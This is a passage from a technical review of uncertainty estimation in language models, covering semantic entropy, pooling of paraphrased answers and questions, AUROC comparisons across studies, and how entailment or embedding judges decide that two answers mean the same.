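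Other tests suggest that competition between wordings can be very small when the format is clear. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) asked models about dice rolls and similar events and measured the probabilities of the expected tokens, such as "2". It found that very little probability went to anything else, including "two". But some tests still compare whole strings, so the wording of an option could affect the result. For example, *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a set of healthcare exam questions, includes a method that picks the option with the highest length-normalised probability.

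### Does a more probable string mean a better answer?

A rare string can be at a disadvantage even when it has no paraphrases. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) asked two models to decode sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded sentence has exactly one correct decoding, but both models were more accurate when that decoding was a probable sentence. When the correct answer was an improbable sentence that closely resembled a probable one, they wrote the probable sentence more often than the correct one. This bias toward common text may also explain why Holtzman and colleagues' division helped. Pooling can't correct the bias here, because there are no other wordings to add.

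Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured the link between sequence probability and correctness more broadly, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, six tests, and eight decoding methods (procedures for choosing tokens). The result depended on what they compared.

Across questions in the same test, answers with higher sequence probability were usually more likely to be correct. The link was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the link was negative for most models without instruction training. Unpooled probability therefore helps predict which questions a model can answer, and pooled scores have to improve on it to justify the extra computation.

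Among 32 answers to the same question, there was almost no link on average between an answer's probability and its correctness. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on every test except MATH500, where the average was positive. Changing the decoding settings to produce more probable strings didn't reliably raise accuracy either. So even if an answer's probability helps to decide whether to trust the model on a question, it helps little in choosing among several sampled answers.

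Zenn and Geiping also compared two ways of voting among the samples. Self-consistency pools by counting, so a program extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most common one. A weighted version counts each vote in proportion to the sample's sequence probability. The simple count generally did better, which they attribute to the lack of a relationship between probability and correctness among samples for the same question.

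The simple count is also preferable mathematically. A probable string already appears more often in the samples, so weighting it by its probability counts that probability twice. On average, a meaning class $c$ gets a share of the simple vote equal to its pooled probability, $\sum_{s \in c} p(s)$, but its weighted vote is proportional to $\sum_{s \in c} p(s)^2$. In the earlier example, where the model answers 15 pages in three wordings and 20 pages in one, 15 pages gets 66% of the simple vote and 58% of the weighted vote. If the right answer's probability were split among enough wordings, the weighted vote would pick the wrong answer.

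Zenn and Geiping's samples differ in reasoning and final answers as well as wording, so their study does not isolate the effect of paraphrase. But it shows that the probability of one string is a weak basis for choosing between answers.

### Rewording the question

A model might also give different answers to paraphrases of the same question, such as "How long is the report?" and "What is the length of the report?" Sampling many answers to only one wording would not reveal this disagreement.

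Pooling over questions means averaging the answer probabilities across $m$ wordings $x_1, \dots, x_m$:

$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(c \mid x_i)$$

Suppose a model answers "15 pages" with probability 0.95 to one wording of a question and "20 pages" with probability 0.95 to another, with the remaining 0.05 going to the other answer in each case. The semantic entropy is 0.20 nats for each wording. Averaging the two distributions gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and raises the entropy to 0.69 nats. Grouping paraphrases of an answer cannot raise the entropy, but averaging over wordings of the question never gives a value below the mean of their separate entropies. The increase over that mean measures how much the model's answer depends on the question's wording.

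Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. They fixed the total number of answers at 6 or 12 and varied how many paraphrases of the question those answers came from. To measure uncertainty, they turned each answer into a vector, with similar answers close together, and added up the variance in every dimension. These are the AUROC values for GPT-3.5:

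| Wordings × answers to each | Total answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 6 | 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 12 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers to six wordings did slightly better than twelve answers to one wording, though these totals leave out the work of writing the paraphrases. The gain wasn't specific to this measure of variance. The AUROC of semantic entropy also rose, from 0.756 to 0.803 on TriviaQA with six answers. The paper describes these gains as better calibration, but AUROC only measures ranking. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC but lowered accuracy, while paraphrasing the question didn't lower accuracy.

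The average gives every paraphrase the same weight, but users almost always ask some questions in one common form. If a model fails only on an unusual rewording, the averaged score may understate how reliable it is in ordinary use.

Cox and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters: a base version trained only to predict text, and a chat version trained further on human preferences. Spreading twelve answers over six wordings raised the chat version's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base version's AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.875 to 0.881 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.779 on Natural Questions. Cox and colleagues suggest that the further training made the model depend more on exact wording. The results fit that explanation, but one pair of small models is weak evidence for a general rule.

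Their other evidence that the chat version is more sensitive to wording is weaker. They calculate the share of the total variance that comes from differences between wordings, and it is somewhat higher for the chat version. To avoid dividing by zero, they add a small constant, which makes the share exactly one half whenever all the answers coincide. If the published figures are averages over questions, as they appear to be, a model could look more sensitive to wording just because it repeats itself more.

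Some similar methods don't separate the effect of wording from chance. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes sampling one answer per paraphrase and grouping the answers by meaning. Unless decoding is deterministic, those answers could differ even if the wording had no effect. Sampling several answers to each paraphrase, as Cox and colleagues did, gives some idea of how much answers vary by chance.

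Averaging confidence is also different from pooling answers. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes a method by Zollo and Zemel (2025) called prompt ensembles. The model answers the original question and several paraphrases, and the score is the average length-normalised probability of the answers. The idea is that answers the model is sure of should stay the same across paraphrases, but the score doesn't measure whether they do. Five contradictory answers, each with a probability of 0.9, would still score 0.9. Pooling them by meaning would give each answer a fifth of the total.

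### When rewording helps less

Newer results are mixed. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods on four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Two of the methods used the original question and four rewrites. One had a competitive AUROC, though not the highest, and the other was not among the strongest. Several methods that sampled five answers to the original question did better. The methods also differ in how they turn answers into a score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording as Cox and colleagues' does. The results do suggest that a good way of comparing answers can matter more than extra wordings of the question.

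*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions, where the wording of the answers can't interfere. Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of one. It uses questions with known answers to choose a cutoff so that the set contains the right option at a target rate, here 90%. Xin and colleagues set the cutoff on original questions and then tested it on reworded ones. They also counted how many options entered or left the set when a question was reworded.

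For Qwen3-8B, averaging the model's own probabilities over six wordings made the sets less stable. The average number of options that changed rose from 0.36 to 0.58, and the sets contained the right answer only 86% of the time, short of the target. Averaging did help when applied instead to the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations and the correct answers. The average number of changed options then fell from 0.20 to 0.17. But the classifier alone, with no paraphrases in its training or use, had already cut the average set from 2.9 options to 1.4, and averaging over six wordings made only a small further difference.

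Not every task is very sensitive to rewording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* tested 24 scenarios twice and measured how far the distribution over answers moved when the prompt changed. The shift caused by paraphrasing stayed within a preset limit in 93.8% of cases in one run and 100% in the other. Reordering the same evidence had a larger effect, so averaging over paraphrases alone would miss some of the model's sensitivity to presentation.

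Paraphrasing can also change the question. "How long is the report?" could refer to pages or reading time. If a language model rewrites it as "How many pages does the report have?", the answers may agree only because the rewrite removed the ambiguity. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) found this kind of effect when testing whether uncertainty scores could identify ambiguous questions. When a language model paraphrased the questions freely, the measured uncertainty fell below that of a baseline with no rewriting, and the AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.637. The AUROC was 0.708 with rewrites that followed fixed rules, such as replacing words with synonyms, and so left the ambiguity in place.

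## Question-answering tests of scores with and without pooling

Pooling discards useful information if models vary their wording more when they don't know the answer, so only experiments can show whether pooling helps. Researchers usually ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, calculate an uncertainty score for each question with and without pooling, and compare the AUROC of the two scores.

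### How to calculate the score

Most tests follow a procedure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar and colleagues revised:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question and record the probability of each.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the equivalence judge accepts the two as the same answer, add the new one to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
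3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Divide each group's total by the sum of all the totals, so that the results add up to 1.
5. Calculate the entropy of the results.

The judge is usually a bidirectional entailment test, in which a language model checks whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Step 4 is necessary because ten samples rarely include every string the model could generate, so the raw totals don't add up to 1.

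A simpler version replaces the probabilities with each group's share of the samples. If seven of ten samples mean 15 pages and three mean 20 pages, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61 nats. Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy. They needed it for GPT-4 because its token probabilities were not available when they ran their experiments. With enough samples, the shares approach the true pooled probabilities.

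Kuhn and colleagues originally used a different formula for step 5. It averages $-\ln p$ over the groups, giving each group equal weight:

$$-\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

They describe this as an unbiased estimate of the entropy, but it is biased if each group counts once. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 nats, while the actual entropy is 0.33 nats. Farquhar and colleagues' version fixes this by weighting each group by its probability.

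Researchers still use both the weighted and count-only versions of semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect false output, includes the weighted version as a standard method. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses counts and also records the average log-probability per token of one answer from the largest group. This average might flag a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, even though the semantic entropy would be zero.

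### Length normalisation

Without length normalisation, long answers add more to the entropy than short ones, even when the model is equally sure of both. In logarithms, the normalised value is an average over the string's $N$ tokens:

$$\ln \bar p(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as assuming that a model's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on the length of its answer. This assumption can be wrong. If the correct answer to a trivia question is usually a word or two, a long answer may be a sign that the model doesn't know, and dividing by length hides that sign. In their experiments, normalisation made a large difference on a test with answers of mixed length and none on a test with very short answers. Farquhar and colleagues kept normalisation mainly because it had worked in preliminary experiments.

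Normalisation also changes each string's weight in the pooled total. In the earlier example, the model writes "20 pages" with probability 0.34, "15 pages" with 0.30, "fifteen pages" with 0.22 and "It is 15 pages long" with 0.14. If the last string has six tokens and the others have three, including the end-of-text token, the normalised values are 0.70, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.72, so the least probable string gets the largest weight.

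The same string can also appear several times among the samples. The formulas in *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) add one term per sample, so a string that appears four times contributes its probability four times. This counts probability twice, once through how often the string is sampled and again through the probability added each time, as the weighted vote did in Zenn and Geiping's experiments.

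The table shows the effect of pooling on ten sampled answers: "15 pages" four times, "20 pages" three times, "fifteen pages" twice and "It is 15 pages long" once.

| Method | Weight of 15 | Weight of 20 | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True pooled probabilities | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Counts only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Probabilities, added once per sample | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Normalised probabilities, added once per sample | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

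The normalised version is close to the counts because the four normalised values are similar, so each sample gets about the same weight. This may be why the two versions often perform alike in experiments.

### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a now-obsolete family of models, in sizes from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions that the model has to answer from memory. In CoQA, the model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it, as in a conversation.

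A program marked an answer correct if its Rouge-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. Rouge-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The threshold is lenient. If the reference is "15 pages", the wrong answer "20 pages" shares one of two words, scores 0.5 and passes. But such cases can't have been very common, since in a check of 200 answers the marks agreed with human judgments 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

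These are the results for the largest model:

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Distinct meanings in ten samples, question answered correctly | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Distinct meanings in ten samples, question answered wrongly | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of the number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of length-normalised string entropy | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.767 |

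The model gave about twice as many different answers to the trivia questions it got wrong as to those it got right. Counting the distinct meanings, without using probabilities, was nearly as good as string entropy on TriviaQA but much worse on CoQA, where the sampled answers to most questions had only one or two meanings.

Pooling improved AUROC over length-normalised string entropy by 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA, and the gap widened with more samples. When an answer was marked correct only if it matched the reference exactly, the gap on CoQA almost disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.675 for semantic entropy and 0.673 for string entropy. That makes sense, because exact matching counts a correct answer in different words as an error. Uncertainty about wording, which pooling removes, then helps to predict the mark.

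### Full-sentence answers and other rivals

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024 on six models, now also old, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary mathematics). The models had to answer in one complete sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters.

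The researchers withheld the passages that normally come with some of these questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether sampled answers were equivalent, and GPT-4 to check each final answer against the reference answer.

Kuhn and colleagues compared semantic entropy with length-normalised string entropy and two other methods. One was P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022. The model receives a prompt containing the question, a list of its own sampled answers and one proposed answer, and judges whether the proposed answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the option "true". In an example that Kuhn and colleagues reproduce, the question is "Who was the third president of the United States?", the list includes James Monroe, John Adams and Thomas Jefferson, and the proposed answer is James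 Monroe. The prompt also contains up to 20 solved examples, so the method needs some questions with known answers.

The other method was a logistic regression classifier that used the model's final internal activations for a question to predict whether the answer would be correct. Each dataset provided 400 questions with known answers for training.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for string entropy and 0.687 for the classifier. The count-only version of semantic entropy did about as well as the weighted one. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, which is likely in real use.

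Only the comparison with string entropy gives much evidence about pooling. P(True) includes all the sampled answers in the model's prompt, so the model's output can already reflect that several of them mean the same. The classifier doesn't use sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues also found that P(True) improved with model size, so its poor result may not carry over to today's much stronger models. Kuhn and colleagues had found P(True) much worse than semantic entropy, but they used only 10 solved examples and a smaller model than the original work on P(True) did.

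The gap between semantic and string entropy was 0.099, several times larger than Kuhn and colleagues had found. Longer answers are a plausible reason, because a full sentence can be worded in many more ways than a name or a date. But the models, marking method and equivalence judge also differed.

### Which comparisons isolate pooling

A clean test of pooling would calculate the same formula twice from the same samples, first with every distinct string in its own group and then with paraphrases grouped together. Any difference in AUROC would come from the grouping. This is easy with the count-only version, because the first calculation only requires replacing the entailment test with exact matching.

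The usual comparison with string entropy changes the formula as well as the pooling, so the two scores can differ even when there are no paraphrases to pool. Researchers often estimate string entropy as the average of $-\ln p$ over the samples. Suppose all ten samples are the same string, with probability 0.9. The string entropy estimate is 0.11 nats, but semantic entropy is zero because there is only one group and step 4 rescales its weight to 1.

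Studies can also differ in which answer they mark. Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues calculated entropy from random samples but marked a separate answer, which they generated with settings that favour probable text. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that this mixes two distributions, because the score and the marked answer come from different ones. It proposes marking the most probable meaning class among the samples instead. That seems right for a system that returns the pooled answer, but many systems return a greedily decoded one.

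### Is one string enough?

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger and colleagues compared scores that need ten answers with their preferred score, the probability of a single greedily decoded answer without length normalisation.

They tested the scores on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and on Falcon Mamba, with 7 billion. Each came in a base version and an instruction-trained version. The questions were from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP, and the models answered either in short phrases or in full sentences. The rival scores used ten samples each, at whichever of three temperatures had worked best on separate questions. The table gives the mean AUROC over 18 settings, each a combination of model, answer length and marking method:

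| Score | Pooled | Answers generated for the score | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String entropy | No | 10 | 0.677 |
| Length-normalised string entropy | No | 10 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 10 | 0.690 |
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | Yes | 10 | 0.703 |
| Count-only semantic entropy | Yes | 10 | 0.707 |
| Probability of the greedy answer | No | 1 | 0.721 |

Pooling raised the AUROC of entropy by 0.013 without length normalisation and by 0.014 with it. These are the most direct comparisons in the table, and they agree well with Kuhn and colleagues' results. Pooling helped more with longer answers. Averaged over the six models, it raised the length-normalised AUROC by 0.009 for short phrases marked by word overlap and by 0.028 for full sentences marked by a language model. Even the gain for full sentences was much smaller than the 0.099 in Farquhar and colleagues'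 test.

The score from the single greedy answer was still the best overall and in 13 of the 18 settings. It lost to a pooled score in all three settings with the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B, and it also lost in two settings with full sentences from Falcon Mamba. The 70B model is the closest of the six to the models people use now, so its results may matter more than the average, although one model is not much evidence.

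The single-string score differs from semantic entropy in more than the lack of pooling, so this doesn't show that pooling is useless. The single-string score measures the probability of the answer that the program marks, while entropy describes the whole spread of answers to the question. In the pages example, the semantic entropy is 0.64 whichever answer the system returns, but the pooled probability is 0.34 for an answer of 20 and 0.66 for an answer of 15. It would therefore be fairer to compare the single-string score with the pooled probability of the greedy answer's meaning. Aichberger and colleagues leave testing a similar score, the probability of the most probable meaning class, to future work.

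Their score isn't normalised for length, so some of its success in predicting errors may also come from the length of the answer, which can be a good predictor by itself. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared 14 scores on question-answering tests in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, and the length of the answer was among the best three in 31% of cases.

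Some earlier evidence favours sampling. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Cole and colleagues in which agreement among samples generally predicted errors better than likelihood did, especially for ambiguous questions. The single-string score also requires token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide.

### Newer comparisons

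The ranking of the scores depends partly on how the answers are marked. Ielanskyi and colleagues used several language models and prompts as markers and averaged the AUROC over them. With this average, length-normalised semantic entropy was among the top three scores in 56% of question-answering tests, compared with 38% for the single greedy string and 13% for semantic entropy without normalisation. Neither version of string entropy was in the top three in any test.

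For each score, they then chose the marking method that gave it the best results. The single-string score now ranked in the top three in 69% of cases and length-normalised semantic entropy in 67%, so a researcher could make either look best. When a single language model marked the answers, the standard deviation of a score's average AUROC could reach 0.04, about three times the gain from pooling in Aichberger and colleagues' table. Some of this error would cancel when two scores share the same marks, but small differences between methods still call for caution.

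Their results on length normalisation are hard to reconcile. They conclude that it was harmful in almost all the settings they tried, which included writing code and text under constraints as well as question answering. Yet in the question-answering ranking, semantic entropy did far better with normalisation than without it. They suggest that count-only semantic entropy may do well because it ignores sequence probabilities and so avoids the harm from normalisation.

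More evidence for counting comes from *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), whose experiments include GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. One of its tables gives these AUROC values for a single model:

| Dataset | Length-normalised string entropy | Semantic entropy | Count-only semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ | 0.556 | 0.577 | 0.594 |
| CoQA | 0.672 | 0.640 | 0.696 |
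| DROP | 0.598 | 0.596 | 0.644 |
| GSM8K | 0.502 | 0.454 | 0.533 |
| NQ-Open | 0.566 | 0.508 | 0.561 |
| SQuAD | 0.656 | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| SVAMP | 0.687 | 0.503 | 0.644 |
| TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.745 | 0.759 |

The count-only version beat the weighted version on all eight datasets, by 0.055 on average, possibly in part because the weighted version counts probability twice. Against string entropy, the count-only version won on five datasets and lost on three, and its average was only 0.012 higher. The standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.04, so most of the individual differences are within the noise. The weighted version beat string entropy on only two datasets, so testing semantic entropy only in its weighted form would have suggested that pooling was harmful.

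Sun and colleagues found a much larger benefit, but tested only 200 TriviaQA questions. Averaged over Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.670 for semantic entropy and 0.475 for string entropy, which is slightly worse than guessing. A prompt-based score, the model's probability that its answer is false, had an AUROC of 0.586. Adding a third model, Mistral 7B, raised semantic entropy's average to 0.687 and lowered string entropy's to 0.416. String entropy did far better in the other studies, so its weak results here probably exaggerate the benefit of pooling.

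A pooled score can also do well on one dataset and fail on another. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for semantic entropy on one benchmark and 0.54 on another, both with Llama 3.2 1B. The model got very few answers right on the second benchmark, so any score had few correct answers to distinguish from wrong ones.

Old and small models remain common in this research. Raveendran and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2026, but its experiments use Falcon 7B, Llama 2 and Gemma 7B. The strongest current models make fewer mistakes on these datasets, and their remaining mistakes may differ in kind, so the size of the benefit for them is uncertain.

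### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Two chains almost never match, even when they reach the same conclusion, so it is natural to compare only the final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) does this to choose training examples. The method samples several chains for a question, groups their final answers by meaning and calculates the entropy from the counts. If the entropy is low, it keeps the majority answer and one of the chains that led to it.

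Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested how well agreement between final answers predicts correctness, using three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. Their agreement score, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is semantic confidence estimated from counts. They compared it with stated confidence, the number a model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer. They also tried a simple average of the two scores.

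Most of the tasks were multiple-choice and the rest had numeric answers, so there were few paraphrases to group. The experiment therefore can't show whether pooling beats not pooling, but it does show how useful agreement is once wording is no longer a problem. These are the mean AUROC values:

| Tasks | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
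| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Agreement among samples performed slightly worse than stated confidence at the same number of samples, but combining the two worked better than either alone. Using both scores with two samples worked better than using one score with eight. The scores evidently fail in different cases. A model can repeat a wrong answer while reporting low confidence, or report high confidence in an answer that changes from one sample to the next.

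Some individual results differ from the averages. With eight samples, agreement did better than stated confidence on law questions (0.668 against 0.594) and on the AIME mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.817), although the AIME set had only 60 problems.

Long reasoning may make agreement between samples less informative. In a separate comparison with gpt-oss-20b, using equal numbers of tokens, agreement was a much weaker signal when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. Del and colleagues point out that a reasoning model can consider and reject several answers within one chain of reasoning. Some of the uncertainty that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples may then appear only in the reasoning.

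## How well programs judge that two answers mean the same

Every pooled uncertainty score depends on a program that judges whether two answers mean the same. These programs sometimes treat paraphrases as different or conflicting answers as equivalent, and their error rate depends on the kind of program and on the answers.

### The entailment test step by step

One text entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. "The report has 15 pages and two maps" entails "The report has 15 pages", but the second doesn't entail the first. Two statements that entail each other are true in the same circumstances, so it makes sense to count them as equivalent.

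Kuhn and colleagues automated this test with DeBERTa-large, a small language model with further training on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human labels. For any two texts, the model outputs one of three labels: entailment, contradiction, or neutral, which means that the first text neither implies the second nor rules it out. Suppose the question is "How long is the report?" and the answers are "15 pages" and "It is 15 pages long". The test has four steps:

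1. Attach the question to both answers, which gives "How long is the report? 15 pages" and "How long is the report? It is 15 pages long".
2. Run the model on the two texts in that order, with a separator between them, and record the label.
3. Swap the texts and run the model again.
4. Count the answers as equivalent only if both labels are "entailment".

The first step is needed because "15 pages" alone is not a statement and so can't entail anything.

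The program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, and each comparison takes two runs of DeBERTa. Sorting ten answers therefore takes nine comparisons (18 runs) if they all mean the same, and 45 comparisons (90 runs) if they all differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues considered this a small amount of computation, because one comparison took less time than generating a single token with the model under test.

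### Other kinds of judge

A general-purpose language model can do the same job with a suitable prompt. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model the question and both answers, then asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second, with the same three labels as possible replies. They compared several language models with DeBERTa and chose GPT-3.5 for their sentence-length tests because its labels agreed well with human raters and led to good error detection. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and current models should make fewer obvious mistakes. This method takes more computation, though, because each comparison requires two calls to a large model.

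Embeddings take much less computation. An encoder turns each answer into a vector, and the program compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ten answers need ten runs of the encoder, however many groups there are. But similarity is a matter of degree, so the program still needs a threshold above which two answers count as the same.

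Raveendran and colleagues leave that decision to a clustering algorithm, k-medoids, which picks one real answer as the centre of each group and assigns the other answers to the nearest centre. Their program tries different numbers of groups, rejects any grouping with a group that is too spread out, and favours groups that are compact and far apart. But it allows a single group only when all the vectors are practically identical. Nine answers of "15 pages" and one of "fifteen pages" would therefore end up in at least two groups. Counting then gives an entropy of 0.33 nats, the kind of false alarm that pooling is supposed to prevent.

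For numerical answers, the simplest program rewrites each answer in a standard form and checks for exact matches. It might convert number words to digits and remove everything except the number and its unit, so that "15 pages", "fifteen pages" and "It is 15 pages long" all become "15 pages". Matching is always an equivalence relation, because two answers match exactly when their standard forms are identical. But the program handles only the variations its author thought of. It needs another rule to match "$0.10" with "10 cents", and its author has to decide whether "about 15 pages" should keep the "about".

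### Agreement with human labels

To check the entailment test, Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand whether the answers meant the same in 300 samples from each of their two datasets. DeBERTa's classifications matched these labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (their appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA).

These are good results for a single judgment, but each uncertainty score depends on several. If ten answers all mean the same, the judge has to get nine comparisons right. With 92.7% accuracy and independent errors, it would get all nine right for only about half of such questions. Missing one paraphrase among the ten raises the entropy from zero to 0.33 nats. The real failure rate is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster on a few difficult questions and many samples are exact copies of one another.

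Agreement with human labels is also an incomplete measure. Most answers to a CoQA question meant the same thing, so a judge that accepted every pair might agree with the labels quite often even though it couldn't tell different meanings apart. It would help to count missed paraphrases and false matches separately, since missed paraphrases raise the entropy and false matches lower it.

Accuracy fell sharply for answers sampled at a high temperature of 1.5, where only 61% of 100 verdicts were correct. Many of those answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, so their meaning was often unclear. At high temperatures, length-normalised string entropy predicted errors on CoQA better than semantic entropy did.

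### Where standard judges fail

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested three standard methods for judging equivalence on pairs of answers chosen to be difficult. The methods used an entailment model, a general-purpose encoder, and a language model's hidden states (its internal activations) at the last token of the answer.

Researchers tested the general encoder by having a language model change only the key fact in correct answers. One answer said that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859, and the altered version named Alfred Wallace as the author. To test the hidden states, they looked for correct and incorrect answers that ended in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". For the entailment model, they paired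 the shortest correct answer to each question with the longest, and full-sentence answers with the dataset's short reference answers, such as "Paris".

The table shows the mean scores, along with those of a judge that Hoche and colleagues trained. Each test had 1,000 pairs, except the one with shared endings, which had 491.

| Pairs | Same answer? | Standard judge | Its mean score | Trained judge |
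| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key fact changed | No | General encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Shared ending, different fact | No | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and short reference | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full sentence and short reference | Yes | General encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The general encoder gave pairs of answers that contradict each other a score of 0.91 on average, and pairs that agree only 0.36. Any threshold that accepts most of the agreeing pairs therefore also accepts most of the contradictory ones. High scores for contradictory pairs would do no harm if agreeing pairs scored even higher, because a strict threshold could still separate the two.

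The entailment model, DeBERTa, scored only 0.29 partly because of how the score is defined. In Hoche and colleagues' example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one adds that he published the book in 1859. The short answer doesn't entail the date, so even a perfect entailment model would reject that direction. But the score averages both directions, and the long answer does entail the short one, so a perfect model would score at least 0.5. DeBERTa therefore often missed the easier entailment, from long to short, as well.

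Its score of 0.27 for comparing full sentences with short references looks even worse, since "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" are equivalent as answers to the question. The paper generally defines the entailment judge as receiving the question with both answers, but it doesn't mention including the question in these tests. If the question was left out, that would explain some of the low scores.

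### A judge trained on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues trained their own judge without asking anyone to label paraphrases. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. They assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing and that a correct answer never means the same thing as an incorrect one. This gave usable examples for the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer.

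Each training example has three answers to the same question: a correct answer $a$, another correct answer $b$, and an incorrect answer $w$. An encoder turns each answer, with the question attached, into a vector. If $s$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the training reduces

$$\max\big(0,\; s(a, w) - s(a, b) + 0.2\big)$$

Suppose the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.6, and the first has a similarity of 0.7 to the incorrect one. The loss is 0.3, and training changes the encoder to reduce it. The loss reaches zero once the similarity between the correct answers exceeds the other similarity by at least 0.2.

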